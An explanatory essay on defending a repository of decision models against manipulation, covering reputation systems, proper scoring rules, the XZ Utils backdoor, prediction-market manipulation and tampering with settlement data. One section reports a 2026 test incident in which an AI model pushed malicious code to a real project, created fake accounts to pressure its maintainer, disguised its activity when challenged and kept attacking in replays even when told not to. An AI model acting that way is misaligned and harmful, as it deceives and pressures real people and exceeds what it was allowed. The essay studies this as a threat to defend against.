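Once contributors are inside, the repository needs a way to tell them apart. A reputation is a measure of how far to trust a contributor, computed from past behaviour or accuracy. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, computes it from members' ratings of each other:

1. Each member rates the others by counting good experiences minus bad ones. A negative total counts as zero.
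2. The system scales each member's ratings so that they add up to 1. Nobody can gain extra influence by handing out more praise.
3. The operators choose a few accounts to trust in advance, and these begin with all the trust.
4. In each round, every account passes its trust to others in proportion to its ratings. The system diverts a fixed share of all trust, say 20%, back to the accounts chosen in advance.
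5. The rounds continue until the numbers settle.

Suppose the only account chosen in advance belongs to the operator, who rates a hydrologist and a retired engineer equally. The hydrologist rates only the operator. The engineer gives 80% of their rating to the operator and 20% to a friendly newcomer, who is really the landowner. The landowner's accounts rate only each other. When the calculation converges, the operator has 47% of the trust, the hydrologist and the engineer have 19% each, and the landowner's accounts have 15% between them.

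That 15% is the same whether the landowner has three accounts or three hundred, because the accounts can only divide the trust that honest members give them. In this respect EigenTrust is much better than counting votes. But the engineer gave away only a fifth of a rating, and the landowner ended up with four fifths as much trust as the engineer. Trust that enters the landowner's group never returns to honest members through ratings, so it leaves only through the 20% diverted in each round. Raising that share reduces the landowner's total but also concentrates trust in the accounts that the operators already knew.

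EigenTrust assumes that everyone should trust the same people. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a protocol for users who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. Its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if different groups have incompatible preferences. The worst-case loss per user does not grow with the number of users and grows more slowly than the number of dealings each user has.

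A repository could also base reputation on what happens to people's work. *Robust Content-Driven Reputation* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Pye, 2008) examines systems in which authors gain reputation when their contributions last and lose it when other people undo them. One person with several accounts can exploit this by staging edits that make one of the accounts look good. In a repository of decision models, a formula may also last for years only because nobody has looked at it. The row error in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet, for example, went undetected for three years and would have added to their reputation during that time.

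### Scoring forecasts

Both kinds of reputation measure what other people think of a contributor. A repository can also score a flood model's predictions against recorded events, assuming nobody has falsified the record.

The scoring rule has to be proper, which means that contributors get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Squared error is proper. The penalty is (p − o)², where p is the reported chance and o is 1 if the flood happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is q and reports p expects a penalty of:

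q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The report affects the expected penalty only through (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. A hydrologist who believes the probability is 10% expects a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 10% and 0.10 for reporting zero.

Using the plain distance between p and o as the penalty seems just as reasonable, but it rewards misreporting. The same hydrologist would expect a penalty of 0.18 for reporting 10% and only 0.10 for reporting zero, and so would do better by reporting that a flood is impossible. The logarithmic rule, which is also proper, sets the penalty at minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who reports zero before a flood therefore gets an infinite penalty. This discourages false certainty, but one careless entry can permanently ruin an honest contributor's score.

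Proper scoring ensures that contributors can't improve their expected score by lying about their forecasts, but it doesn't remove outside incentives to lie. The landowner, with $1 million at stake, will readily accept an expected loss of 0.01 points. To protect the estimate, the repository has to base each contributor's influence on their score.

### Influence that contributors earn by being right

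Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* summarises the influence limiter, a rule of this kind that they published in 2007. They designed it for sites that recommend films or books, where attackers use false accounts to promote a product. Applied to floods, it would work as follows.

Every account has a reputation R, which starts very small. Its influence β equals R, up to a maximum of 1. Contributors submit forecasts one after another, and each submission moves the shared estimate part of the way towards what it would be if the contributor had full influence:

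new estimate = (1 − β) × old estimate + β × proposed estimate

When the outcome is known, the account's reputation changes according to whether the proposal was better than the estimate it tried to replace:

new R = R + β × (penalty of old estimate − penalty of proposed estimate)

Suppose a new account has R = 0.01, the shared estimate is 10%, and the contributor proposes 60% after measuring unusually deep snow upstream. The estimate moves to 10.5%. If the river floods, the old estimate's squared error is 0.81 and the proposal's is 0.16, so R rises by 0.01 × 0.65 to 0.0165. If the river doesn't flood, R falls to 0.0065. Repeating the current estimate leaves R unchanged, so a contributor can't build a reputation by agreeing with easy forecasts, such as dry weather in a desert.

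The rule limits damage because an account loses at least as much reputation as the harm it does to the shared estimate. Squared error lies between 0 and 1, so an account can never lose more than β, and its reputation never falls below zero. Over its lifetime, an account can therefore do no more harm than the good it has done plus its starting reputation. If every account starts with R = c / n, an attacker with n accounts can do at most c net damage in total. The attacker can't increase the accounts' combined reputation by spoiling an estimate with one account and repairing it with another, because the first account loses at least as much as the second gains. The limit on damage holds regardless of how many other contributors are honest.

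The rule discards most of what honest newcomers know, because an informed newcomer looks like a random guesser until there are many results to compare. If a contributor's proposals reduce the penalty by 0.05 on average, R grows by about 5% per scored forecast and takes about 95 forecasts to get from 0.01 to 1. For the same protection against 10,000 false accounts instead of 100, newcomers have to start at 0.0001, which only doubles the wait, to about 189 forecasts. Resnick and Sami proved that the total information lost from each honest contributor grows in proportion to log(n / c), and that no rule with the same guarantee can avoid a loss of that order in the worst case. A system that is safe against an unlimited number of false accounts would therefore have to ignore every contributor.

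The guarantee is weaker for decisions near a flip point, because it limits the total squared error across all questions, and an attacker can flip the barrier decision with very little error. With c = 1 and n = 100, each new account has an influence of 0.01. If 23 of them propose zero one after another, the estimate falls from 10% to 10% × 0.99²³ = 7.9%. This adds about 0.0004 to the expected penalty, out of a permitted total of 1. With c = 0.1, all 100 accounts together could only lower the estimate to 9%, but an honest newcomer would then need about 142 forecasts instead of 95. Operators should therefore choose c based on how far the estimate can safely move.

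Resnick and Sami also note that the rule holds contributors responsible only for the immediate effect of a forecast. Someone who understands how the site combines forecasts could submit one that does little harm itself but distorts how the system interprets later ones.

### Rare floods and easy questions

A contributor who needs 95 scored forecasts to earn full influence could get there within a few months by forecasting the river level every day, but would need 95 years with one flood forecast a year. Scores are also unreliable for rare events. If the true chance of a flood is 10%, there is no flood nine times out of ten, and each time a liar who said zero scores better than an honest hydrologist who said 10%.

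Scoring many rivers at once still often fails to identify the better forecast. Over fifty independent stretches, a false forecast of 7.5% scores better than the true 10% whenever four or fewer of them flood, which happens 43% of the time. The honest forecaster would need about 2,300 stretches to expect a lead of two standard errors, the usual minimum for ruling out luck. A repository can get faster feedback by also scoring a model on ordinary water levels, which gauges record every day. But a dishonest author can keep the predictions for ordinary levels accurate and change only the part of the model that deals with extremes.

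A contributor can easily hide one lie in a good average. Suppose a contributor makes 99 honest forecasts with an average penalty of 0.05, then reports zero for the town with the barrier. The expected average after 100 forecasts is 0.0505, compared with 0.0504 if the last one had been honest too. The influence limiter reduces this problem by ignoring agreement with the obvious, but it lets a good forecast for a car park offset a bad one about a $4 million barrier. Keeping separate reputations for different subjects and giving more weight to questions with more money at stake would both help, but neither would stop someone willing to do years of good work on the right subject.

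### The patient contributor

XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* reports that nearly 30,000 packages in the Linux versions Debian and Ubuntu used it. Lasse Collin maintained it alone as an unpaid hobby. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements.

In the spring of 2022, other accounts began to complain that Collin was working too slowly. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* quotes one of them, Jigar Kumar: "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin had already written that his resources were too limited and that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) dates the first change that Jia Tan merged alone to December 2022. As a co-maintainer, Tan could add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024).

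Tan then gradually removed safeguards that might have exposed an attack. According to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025), Tan published a release for the first time in March 2023, disabled part of an outside service's automatic testing in July, and controlled the project's website by January 2024. By then Tan had written more than 500 patches across several projects. The version released on 24 February 2024 contained a backdoor, hidden in files that looked like test data, that would have let its owner run commands on affected computers through their remote-login software. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it about a month later while investigating why logins had become slightly slower.

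None of the reputation systems above would have stopped this, and signing would not have helped either. Collin trusted Tan, so EigenTrust would have passed trust along to Tan. Tan's patches were good and lasted, so Tan would have scored well on survival and accuracy. The influence limiter would have granted Tan full influence long before February 2024. In hindsight, *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) finds Tan's involvement in every part of the project unusual, but concludes that such a pattern is still very hard to tell from that of an enthusiastic, honest contributor.

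The repository can limit how much any one person can change, however well trusted. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) argues that if two out of three separate parties had needed to sign each XZ release, the attacker would have had to compromise a second signer or get the backdoor past one who inspected it. It calls this a paper analysis, since its mechanism was tested only in simulated games. The attack also succeeded partly because XZ relied on one tired volunteer, and a repository that can't find a second reviewer would have to stop updating under such a rule. If a repository has few staff, it makes sense to require two signatures only for components that many models import and for inputs near a flip point.

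### An AI agent that made its own supporters

The XZ attacker spent more than two years on one project, and few people have the patience or money for that. AI agents may greatly reduce the time and money this kind of attack takes. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether AI models could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. It had given them internet access and switched off some safety filters. AISI (2026) describes how one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real open-source project outside the test and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

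Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI's *Incident Report* adds that the model researched the maintainers beforehand, and that when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. An agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. A reputation system that treats each account as one actor with one history would have been wrong about those accounts.

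Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model continued the attack in every replay they observed with all 16, even though it usually answered, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

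The attack failed because a human maintainer examined the code and rejected it, and AISI found no resulting harm. Collin faced similar pressure from accounts that may have belonged to the attacker, and gave way on who should help run the project. A repository's reviewers will face the same pressure when a dozen accounts demand that they accept a new flood estimate. They can ask those accounts for gauge records or a repeatable calculation, and ignore how many accounts are asking.

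## Using market prices to correct distorted estimates

A repository can also invite people who dispute a flood estimate to bet on it in a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts whose value depends on a future event. One contract might pay $1 if the river floods the town by a certain date, and nothing otherwise. A hydrologist who thinks the chance of a flood is 10% values that contract at 10 cents and will buy it at 6 cents. Buying raises the price, selling lowers it, and trading slows once nobody with money to spare thinks the price is far wrong. People therefore read a price of 10 cents as a 10% chance. The price only approximates the average opinion, because traders with more money or more appetite for risk affect it more.

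In a market, splitting the same money among fifty accounts moves the price no further than trading it all from one, so a Sybil attack gains nothing. Newcomers also don't need a track record before their trades can affect the price. Someone who knows that half the river-gauge readings behind an estimate are wrong can trade on that knowledge the same day, and will make money if the errors have distorted the price.

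The repository could compare each model's output with the market price and send the model to a reviewer when the two are far apart. It could also let every model bet on its own estimates and rank the models by their winnings. Both methods make sense only if the price is harder to distort than the models.

### What it costs to push a price

Many sites use an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to trade and sets the price by a formula. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, analyse one such formula, the constant-product rule. The program holds a pool of YES shares, which pay one unit if the event happens, and NO shares, which pay one unit if it doesn't. The price of a YES share is:

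price = NO shares / (NO shares + YES shares)

With 100 shares of each kind, the price is 50%. A manipulator can raise it to 55% with a single trade:

1. The manipulator pays in 10.55 units. The program turns each unit into one YES share and one NO share, since exactly one of the pair will pay out. The pool now holds 110.55 of each.
2. The rule keeps the product of the two holdings at 100 × 100 = 10,000. The program therefore keeps 10,000 / 110.55 = 90.45 YES shares and gives the manipulator the other 20.10.
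3. The new price is 110.55 / (110.55 + 90.45) = 55%.

If 50% was the right probability, the manipulator's 20.10 shares are worth 10.05 units on average. The manipulator has put up about 10.6 units but expects to lose only about 0.5.

The table below shows the cost of several pushes in a pool a thousand times larger, which opened at 50% with 100,000 one-dollar shares of each kind. Two of the pushes end at 8%, the flip point for the $4 million barrier. Each loss is calculated as if the starting price were right.

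| Push | Stake | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | $10,554 | $504 |
| 50% to 70% | $52,753 | $9,109 |
| 10% to 8% | $39,117 | $451 |
| 6% to 8% | $4,224 | $569 |

Moving the price slightly is cheap because the expected loss grows roughly with the square of the distance. Moving it by 20 points costs about eighteen times as much as moving it by 5.

An attacker who wants to stop the barrier needs $39,000 up front, but nine times out of ten there is no flood and the attacker makes about $3,800. If the attacker has $1 million at stake in the decision, manipulating the price is profitable on average when it has more than about a 1 in 2,200 chance of changing the council's mind. A company that sells barriers needs much less cash to push a 6% estimate up to 8%, because shares in unlikely events are cheap.

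### The manipulator as a subsidy

A trader who knows that 50% is right can push the price back down from 55% and expect to earn the $504 that the manipulator expects to lose. In 2009, the economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea built on this idea with a model in which informed traders profit from people who trade for other reasons. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), they found that a manipulator's orders raise the returns to informed trading and can even make the price more accurate.

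Expected tampering could make a market price more accurate. Suppose checking the records for one river takes a hydrologist $500 worth of time. If nobody tampers with the price, it is probably about right, so checking it will earn little. But when traders expect tampering, the hydrologist has a reason to check, and may also find an honest mistake that would otherwise have stayed in the price.

This works only under certain conditions:

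- Correcting the price has to pay. In a $1,000 pool, the push from 50% to 55% leaves about $5 for whoever reverses it, and no hydrologist will check the records for that.
- Somebody has to have independent information. If every trader takes the flood estimate from the same altered model, their bets will support the false figure.
- Informed traders need enough money, because the manipulator may push again after every correction. Twenty pushes from 10% to 8% would cost the attacker only about $9,000 on average, but would tie up about $780,000 if the attacker kept all the shares.
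- Traders have to allow for manipulation. Otherwise they may mistake a large order for inside knowledge and change their own estimates to match.
- The correction has to come before the council votes.

### The older experiments

Early tests of manipulation were mostly reassuring. In 1998 the economist Colin Camerer published an experiment on racetrack betting, where the odds on a horse depend on its share of the money bet. Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, the effect seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. But cancelling a bet removes its money from the odds, so the experiment mainly tested whether other bettors had followed Camerer's lead. It couldn't show whether they would have corrected the odds if the bets had stayed in place. Bettors may also have already agreed fairly closely about the horses, which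 makes the odds harder to shift.

Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied attempts to manipulate election betting in the early twentieth-century United States, where politicians sometimes bet on themselves to look stronger. They also placed 15 bets in two linked markets on the 2000 presidential election. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* cites their work as evidence that manipulation moves prices only briefly. Rasooly and Rozzi are less convinced by the historical cases, because nobody knows what the prices would have been without the manipulation. Fifteen bets in two markets are also too few to detect a small lasting effect.

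In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter gave some traders a reason to manipulate the market by paying them a bonus that depended on the median price. The other traders expected the biased orders and discounted them, so the price was no less accurate than it was without the bonus. However, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan point out in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (2021) that these markets did not fully combine the traders' information even when nobody was manipulating them.

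A later experiment, by Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and Porter in 2013, gave a much worse result. They added forecasters who watched the market without trading and then made investments based on what they saw, which is closer to the position of a council that consults a price. The prices improved the forecasts when there were no manipulators, but with manipulators they contained no useful information, and inexperienced forecasters tended to predict the opposite of the truth.

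### Pushing the price in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test on Manifold, a site where users create markets and trade in the site's currency, mana. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought YES shares in the first group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought NO shares in the second until it fell by 5 points, and left the third alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Prices change for many reasons, but with random assignment these should affect all the groups alike, so a lasting gap between the first two groups must come from the bets.

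The gap started at 10 points and narrowed to about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Other traders had therefore undone a quarter of the push in the first week, but less than half in two months. Some markets had closed by then, and among the 771 still open the gap was 5.9 points.

The push faded faster in busier markets and in those with an outside estimate. To identify markets with an outside estimate, Rasooly and Rozzi checked whether the same question appeared on Metaculus, which collects forecasts without using a market. The table gives the gap after one week, in percentage points.

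| Feature of the market | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| At least the median number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Recent trading, in the 24 hours before the bet | 4.9 | 8.1 |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level, though the other two come fairly close. Only about 9% of the markets had a counterpart on Metaculus. In the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), other people undid 37% of the push within a week, so most of it remained even there.

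Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation is that traders partly learn from the price. Suppose a trader believes a flood has a 10% chance, but gives the market price 40% of the weight in their final estimate. If a manipulator pushes the price to 15%, the trader's estimate becomes 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 10% = 12%, so they will no longer try to bring the price all the way back. An outside estimate gives traders less reason to learn from the price. A flood model in a repository could provide one, as long as nobody has tampered with the model too.

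In the researchers' simulations, the price only partly recovered from a push, even when traders learned nothing from the price. Eleven traders with widely differing opinions reversed only about 40% of a 5-point push. The traders disliked risk and had limited money, so each stopped betting before the price returned to its original level.

At the time, users could donate mana to charity but not exchange it for cash, so they might have corrected prices more readily for real money. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this when Manifold introduced a second currency that users could exchange for dollars. From December 2024 to February 2025, they moved prices in 110 markets using that currency up or down by 4 points, spending an average of $15.72 on each market. The resulting 8-point gap between the two groups shrank substantially over six days, but prices stayed higher every day in the group they had pushed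 up. In markets with recent trading, other traders undid about 43% of the push, compared with 51% in the mana markets. The sample was too small to say whether the currency made a difference.

Manifold's markets were small, and the researchers left out any mana market that would have cost more than 200 mana (worth $2 in donations) to move. In a market starting at 50%, reversing a push of that size would have earned a trader about 10 cents on average. The subsidy argument gives no reason to expect traders to correct a price quickly for 10 cents, so the experiment doesn't refute it. But the result does apply to small markets, which a repository would probably have for most of its models.

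The experiment may also understate the danger, because Rasooly and Rozzi made only one bet per market, while a real manipulator could bet repeatedly and vary the amounts. A 5-point move was probably small enough to look plausible, and they suspect a very large one would persuade fewer people.

### Large markets with real money

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on Polymarket or Kalshi, the two best-known sites where people bet large sums. Doing so would be expensive, and the result is hard to predict. Large markets have more traders looking for mistakes, but Rasooly and Rozzi's model implies that a manipulated price change of a given size could last longer there because reversing it takes more money. Traders might also take a large bet as a sign that the bettor knows something they don't.

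*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) provides better evidence on how much money usually accompanies a price change. It analyses 173.7 million trades, which are public because Polymarket records them on a blockchain. For each type of share, the study estimated how far the price moved per dollar of net buying, and it found a clear relationship for 43% of the nearly 12,000 types. Among these, the median amount that accompanied a 5-point move was $21,773. The median ranged from $6,800 for markets on culture to $110,183 for sports.

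A manipulator would lose only a fraction of these sums, because a trader who moves the price receives shares in return and can sell them later. The sums are also not proof of manipulation, since news and ordinary trading move prices too.

Ibrahim and Zaki also linked the trades to news articles that quoted Polymarket's odds. They divided the markets into five groups by prominence. In the most obscure group, a 5-point move cost about $5,200, and journalists cited the market within a week after 0.55% of sharp moves. In the most prominent group, the figures were about $57,000 and 6.93%. Dividing the cost by the citation rate gives $0.7 million to $1 million per citation in every group, so manipulating obscure markets was not a cheap way to get odds quoted in the news.

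Journalists ignore most obscure markets, so an attacker who manipulates one must also draw attention to its price. A repository could remove that protection by using software that compares every model with its market, including markets where somebody could move the price for a few hundred dollars.

The 2026 California governor's race provides an example of a distorted price. According to an August 2026 article in the Thai business newspaper bangkokbiznews, one Polymarket user spent more than $44,000 on bets that Matt Mahan would win. The price implied a 96% chance of victory, while polls gave him about 4% of the vote. Other traders bet against Mahan and the price gradually fell, as the subsidy argument predicts, but by then news outlets had reported a surge of support and influencers had repeated the claim. A council that voted while the price was high would also have relied on a distorted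 estimate.

The same article describes a Kalshi market that CNN quoted when traders had exchanged only $16,000 in it. Orders in a market of similar size suggested that a few hundred dollars might move the odds by 10 points.

The size of a bet doesn't reveal the trader's motive. The Block's *Polymarket claims no evidence of market manipulation in US election bets* reports that a French trader spent more than $45 million in 2024 on Polymarket bets that Donald Trump would win the presidential election. Some observers suspected that the trader was trying to make Trump look stronger. Polymarket investigated and said it had found no sign of manipulation, and the trader told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2024), "My intent is just making money." Trump won, and the bets paid off. A repository that blocked every large order would also block traders who correct bad prices.

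A manipulator can also try to mislead the traders instead of outbidding them. In August 2026 a fake poll gave Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass an 11-point lead over challenger Nithya Raman. *Gaming the system* (Foster, 2026) reports that several media outlets cited the poll before it turned out to be fake. *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (Allyn, 2026) notes that it may not have been an attempt to rig a market. Someone who wanted to rig one could still use the same method. If the landowner plants false gauge readings that traders rely on, honest traders will pay to move the flood price in the landowner's favour.

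### Trading volume that means nothing

Rasooly and Rozzi found that markets with plenty of trading were harder to distort, so a cautious user might trust only those. But traders can fake volume through wash trading, buying and selling between accounts that the same person or group controls. Someone who sells the same $100 worth of shares back and forth a hundred times creates $10,000 of volume without changing who owns what. They may do this to make a market look popular or to earn rewards that a site pays to active traders.

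Researchers at Columbia University estimated that about a quarter of Polymarket's volume was wash trading. Fortune (2024) had reported suspicions of it shortly before the 2024 presidential election. Wash trades don't have to move the price, but they make a thin market look deep. A user who sees $100,000 of volume may assume that many people have examined the odds when only two accounts have traded.

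A repository should display how much money it would take to move the price by 5 points, because wash trading doesn't increase that amount. With a constant-product pool, anyone can calculate it from the number of shares. On sites where traders post their own offers, the amount is less reliable because traders may withdraw those offers a second later. The repository can also report how much of the money comes from the few largest accounts, although one person may control several of them.

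### When people stop trusting a useful price

Warning users about manipulation may also lead them to ignore good prices. Choo and colleagues measured this with student volunteers at the University of Exeter. Each session had eight traders and four "managers", who had to choose a policy without knowing which of three possible situations was true. The researchers ruled out one false situation for half of the traders and the other false situation for the rest, so no trader knew the answer alone, but together they had enough information to work it out.

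The traders bought and sold three types of share, one for each situation, for two minutes. The managers saw the prices of all the trades and then voted. Each manager gained 400 points if the chosen policy fitted the true situation, lost 400 if it didn't, and gained 100 for keeping the status quo, whatever the situation. A manager aiming for the highest average score should therefore vote for a policy only if it has at least a 62.5% chance of being right.

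In some rounds, two traders were manipulators who would earn 1,000 points if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half the sessions, everyone knew whether a round included manipulators. In the other half, traders and managers without inside knowledge knew only that there was a 50% chance that it did.

When there were no manipulators, the highest price pointed to the true situation more than 90% of the time, whether or not people knew that the market was clean. Yet the share of votes that followed the highest price fell from 89.3% when managers knew it was clean to 75.6% when they were unsure. The unsure managers could have earned an average of 374 points by always following the price, but their suspicion reduced this to 237 points, or 63% of what was available.

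Real manipulators did further damage. The highest price was then right in 75% of markets when everyone knew about the manipulators, and in 68% when they didn't. Following the highest price would still have earned more on average than the status quo, but the managers often voted against it, even when one share cost far more than the others and was usually the right one. They earned fewer than the 100 points they could have had by ignoring the market.

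An attacker who wants a council to disregard an accurate flood price may therefore only need to start a rumour that it is rigged. To counter the rumour, a repository needs evidence about that particular market, such as who holds the largest positions, what it would cost to move the price, and how well similar prices have predicted past floods. A general warning that prices can be wrong would probably make things worse. Specific evidence might help, since managers in the experiment were most willing to follow prices in the four sessions with manipulators where the prices always pointed to the truth.

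### Which models a market could protect

A market is most useful when people can check a model's predictions soon and many of them know something about the subject. Most decision models contain at least one estimate that does not meet both conditions.

| Estimate | Could a market protect it? |
|---|---|
| A major river's level next week | Probably, since shipping companies, farmers and forecasters have their own information and the result comes quickly |
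| Next year's inflation or wheat price | Yes, because people already trade on these for large sums |
| Rainfall across a region, used by many towns' models | Possibly, if the towns or the repository pay for a deep market |
| The chance of a flood in one small town | Probably not, because few people know enough and the profits are small |
| The share of damage a wall would prevent | Only in part, because nobody can observe the same flood both with and without the wall |
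| The chance of a flood in the 2080s | Hardly, because traders would wait decades for their money |

Markets are worse at correcting even obvious errors when contracts take a long time to settle. A trader who buys flood shares at 8 cents and correctly believes they are worth 10 expects a return of 25%. That is an excellent investment if the contract settles in a year. If it settles in ten years, the return is about 2.3% a year, and the trader may earn more from a savings account.

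Market prices can also give a misleading estimate of what a flood wall would do. A repository could offer bets on flood damage that count only if the town builds the wall, and refund them otherwise. But the council might build only after learning that the river is more dangerous than people thought. The price would then reflect that danger as well as the wall's effect, and a user who compared it with the price of bets that count only if the town doesn't build could wrongly conclude that walls cause damage.

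Where trading would be thin, the repository can deepen the market by funding the pool itself. If it split $100,000 into $500 pools for 200 towns, a trader would earn about $2.50 for reversing a push from 50% to 55% in one of them. If it put the full amount into one pool for a regional rainfall estimate that all 200 towns import, the same correction would earn $504. The regional estimate is also a more valuable target, so this would concentrate the money where an attack would do the most harm.

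The sponsor may not get all of this money back. If a pool opens at 50% and traders correctly move the price to 10%, its shares lose 40% of their value on average. Opening the pool near the best available estimate avoids most of that loss, and Manifold's version of the rule allows this without wasting shares.

An agent could compare a learned model's daily river-level forecasts with current market prices before acting on them. This might expose a backdoor that tests had missed, because the trigger would change the model's forecast but not the traders' bets. It wouldn't help with the rare flood that the council cares about most, unless traders are betting on that too.

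A repository should use even a well-funded market's price only to flag an estimate for review, not to replace it automatically. In the $100,000 pool, a barrier company could move the price from 6% to 8% with about $4,200. If the repository copied that price into the model, the company could change the advice without editing the model itself. If a gap between the price and the model's estimate instead led a reviewer to ask for the gauge records, the company would have to falsify those as well.

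## Protecting the outcomes that models are scored against

A company that wants a town to believe a false flood estimate may also be able to falsify the gauge records used to check it. Under any scheme that rewards accuracy, people can earn the reward either by forecasting what will happen or by making the record match their forecast. The record comes from an outcome source, meaning the sensor, dataset, price or vote used to determine what happened.

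Suppose a repository scores flood models on their forecasts of whether a river gauge will pass 4.5 metres this year. Someone who has forecast a flood, or bet on one, could lift the gauge's float to produce a false reading. If they run the dam upstream, they could release enough water to raise the river itself past the mark. They could also influence whoever decides whether a brief reading of 4.52 metres counts. A second gauge would expose the lifted float but not the released water, because both gauges would correctly record the higher river. It also wouldn't help if the people who decide the outcome ignored the readings.

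### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

In April 2026 Polymarket took bets on the highest temperature in Paris each day. It settled them using readings from an automatic station that the national weather service, Météo-France, runs at Charles de Gaulle airport. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April, each time setting the day's high.

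On 15 April the temperature reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon, fell to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in twelve minutes. Humidity fell sharply at about the same time. Warming air by that much without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, so a heater near the instruments would have caused both changes. A sudden warm, dry wind would too, but other stations should have recorded it. Euronews (2026) reports that other sources showed different figures for the first spike.

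The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each drew more than double the usual amount for Paris that month. One trader made more than $21,000 on 15 April by betting that 18°C would not be the day's highest temperature. Euronews reported that a user made almost €30,000 on 6 April by betting that the temperature would exceed 21°C when the consensus was 18°C.

Météo-France's technicians inspected the station, and the agency filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system. It told DL News that it based the complaint on physical findings on one of its instruments and on the data. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported on 23 April that the police were investigating. Police and court officials declined to give details at that point, so the public did not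 know who had touched the instrument or whether the winning bettors were involved. The popular hair dryer story was an unverified online rumour. *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026) reported that France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket in July, but that order does not establish what happened at the airport.

People noticed the spikes quickly because the station had many users. Ruben Hallali, who runs the weather company HD Rain, was watching it because his company certifies insurance policies that pay out on weather readings, without proof of loss. Traders and independent meteorologists also raised the alarm on a French weather forum. A river gauge in a small town may not have so many people watching it. Hallali also pointed out that pilots and air traffic controllers rely on the airport's readings, so tampering with them could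 endanger people who have no part in the bets.

On 19 April Polymarket's Paris contracts switched to temperature data from another airport, Le Bourget. The thermometer there is no harder to tamper with than the previous one.

### Moving the price of Bitcoin for ten seconds

An attacker can corrupt a recorded outcome without tampering with the sensor, by changing what it measures. On 12 February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start, and nothing otherwise. A new window opens every five minutes. Someone who holds the "up" contract can change the outcome itself, rather than just the contract's odds, by buying enough Bitcoin in the last few seconds to lift its price to at least the starting level. They can then collect on the bet and sell the Bitcoin.

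*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* looks for such trades in more than 60 million Polymarket transactions and in the trading records of Binance, the largest Bitcoin exchange. The main data run from July 2025 to 8 April 2026. Before the launch, Binance trading in the last ten seconds of each five-minute window looked like trading at any other time. Afterwards, one-sided buying or selling in those seconds rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the window. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in windows where the bet was still close to even. Price movements caused by real news usually last, but about a tenth of the final movement reversed within ten seconds, and a quarter did in the near-even windows.

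To find the windows most likely to contain a push, the researchers divided the net buying or selling in the last ten seconds by the typical ten-second amount earlier in the same window. They took the top tenth, 1,613 of 16,073 windows, in which the final burst was at least 16 times the typical amount. The table shows how often the underdog won when a burst backed it, compared with ordinary windows. The last two columns cover the period after Polymarket changed its settlement rule.

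| Favourite's chance late in the window | Underdog wins, Feb–Apr: ordinary | Feb–Apr: with a burst behind it | Aug–Oct: ordinary | Aug–Oct: with a burst behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41.4% | 65.4% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| 60–70% | 29.1% | 68.3% | 32.9% | 16.0% |
| 70–80% | 17.7% | 54.3% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| 80–90% | 8.7% | 54.4% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| 90% or more | 1.0% | 34.2% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

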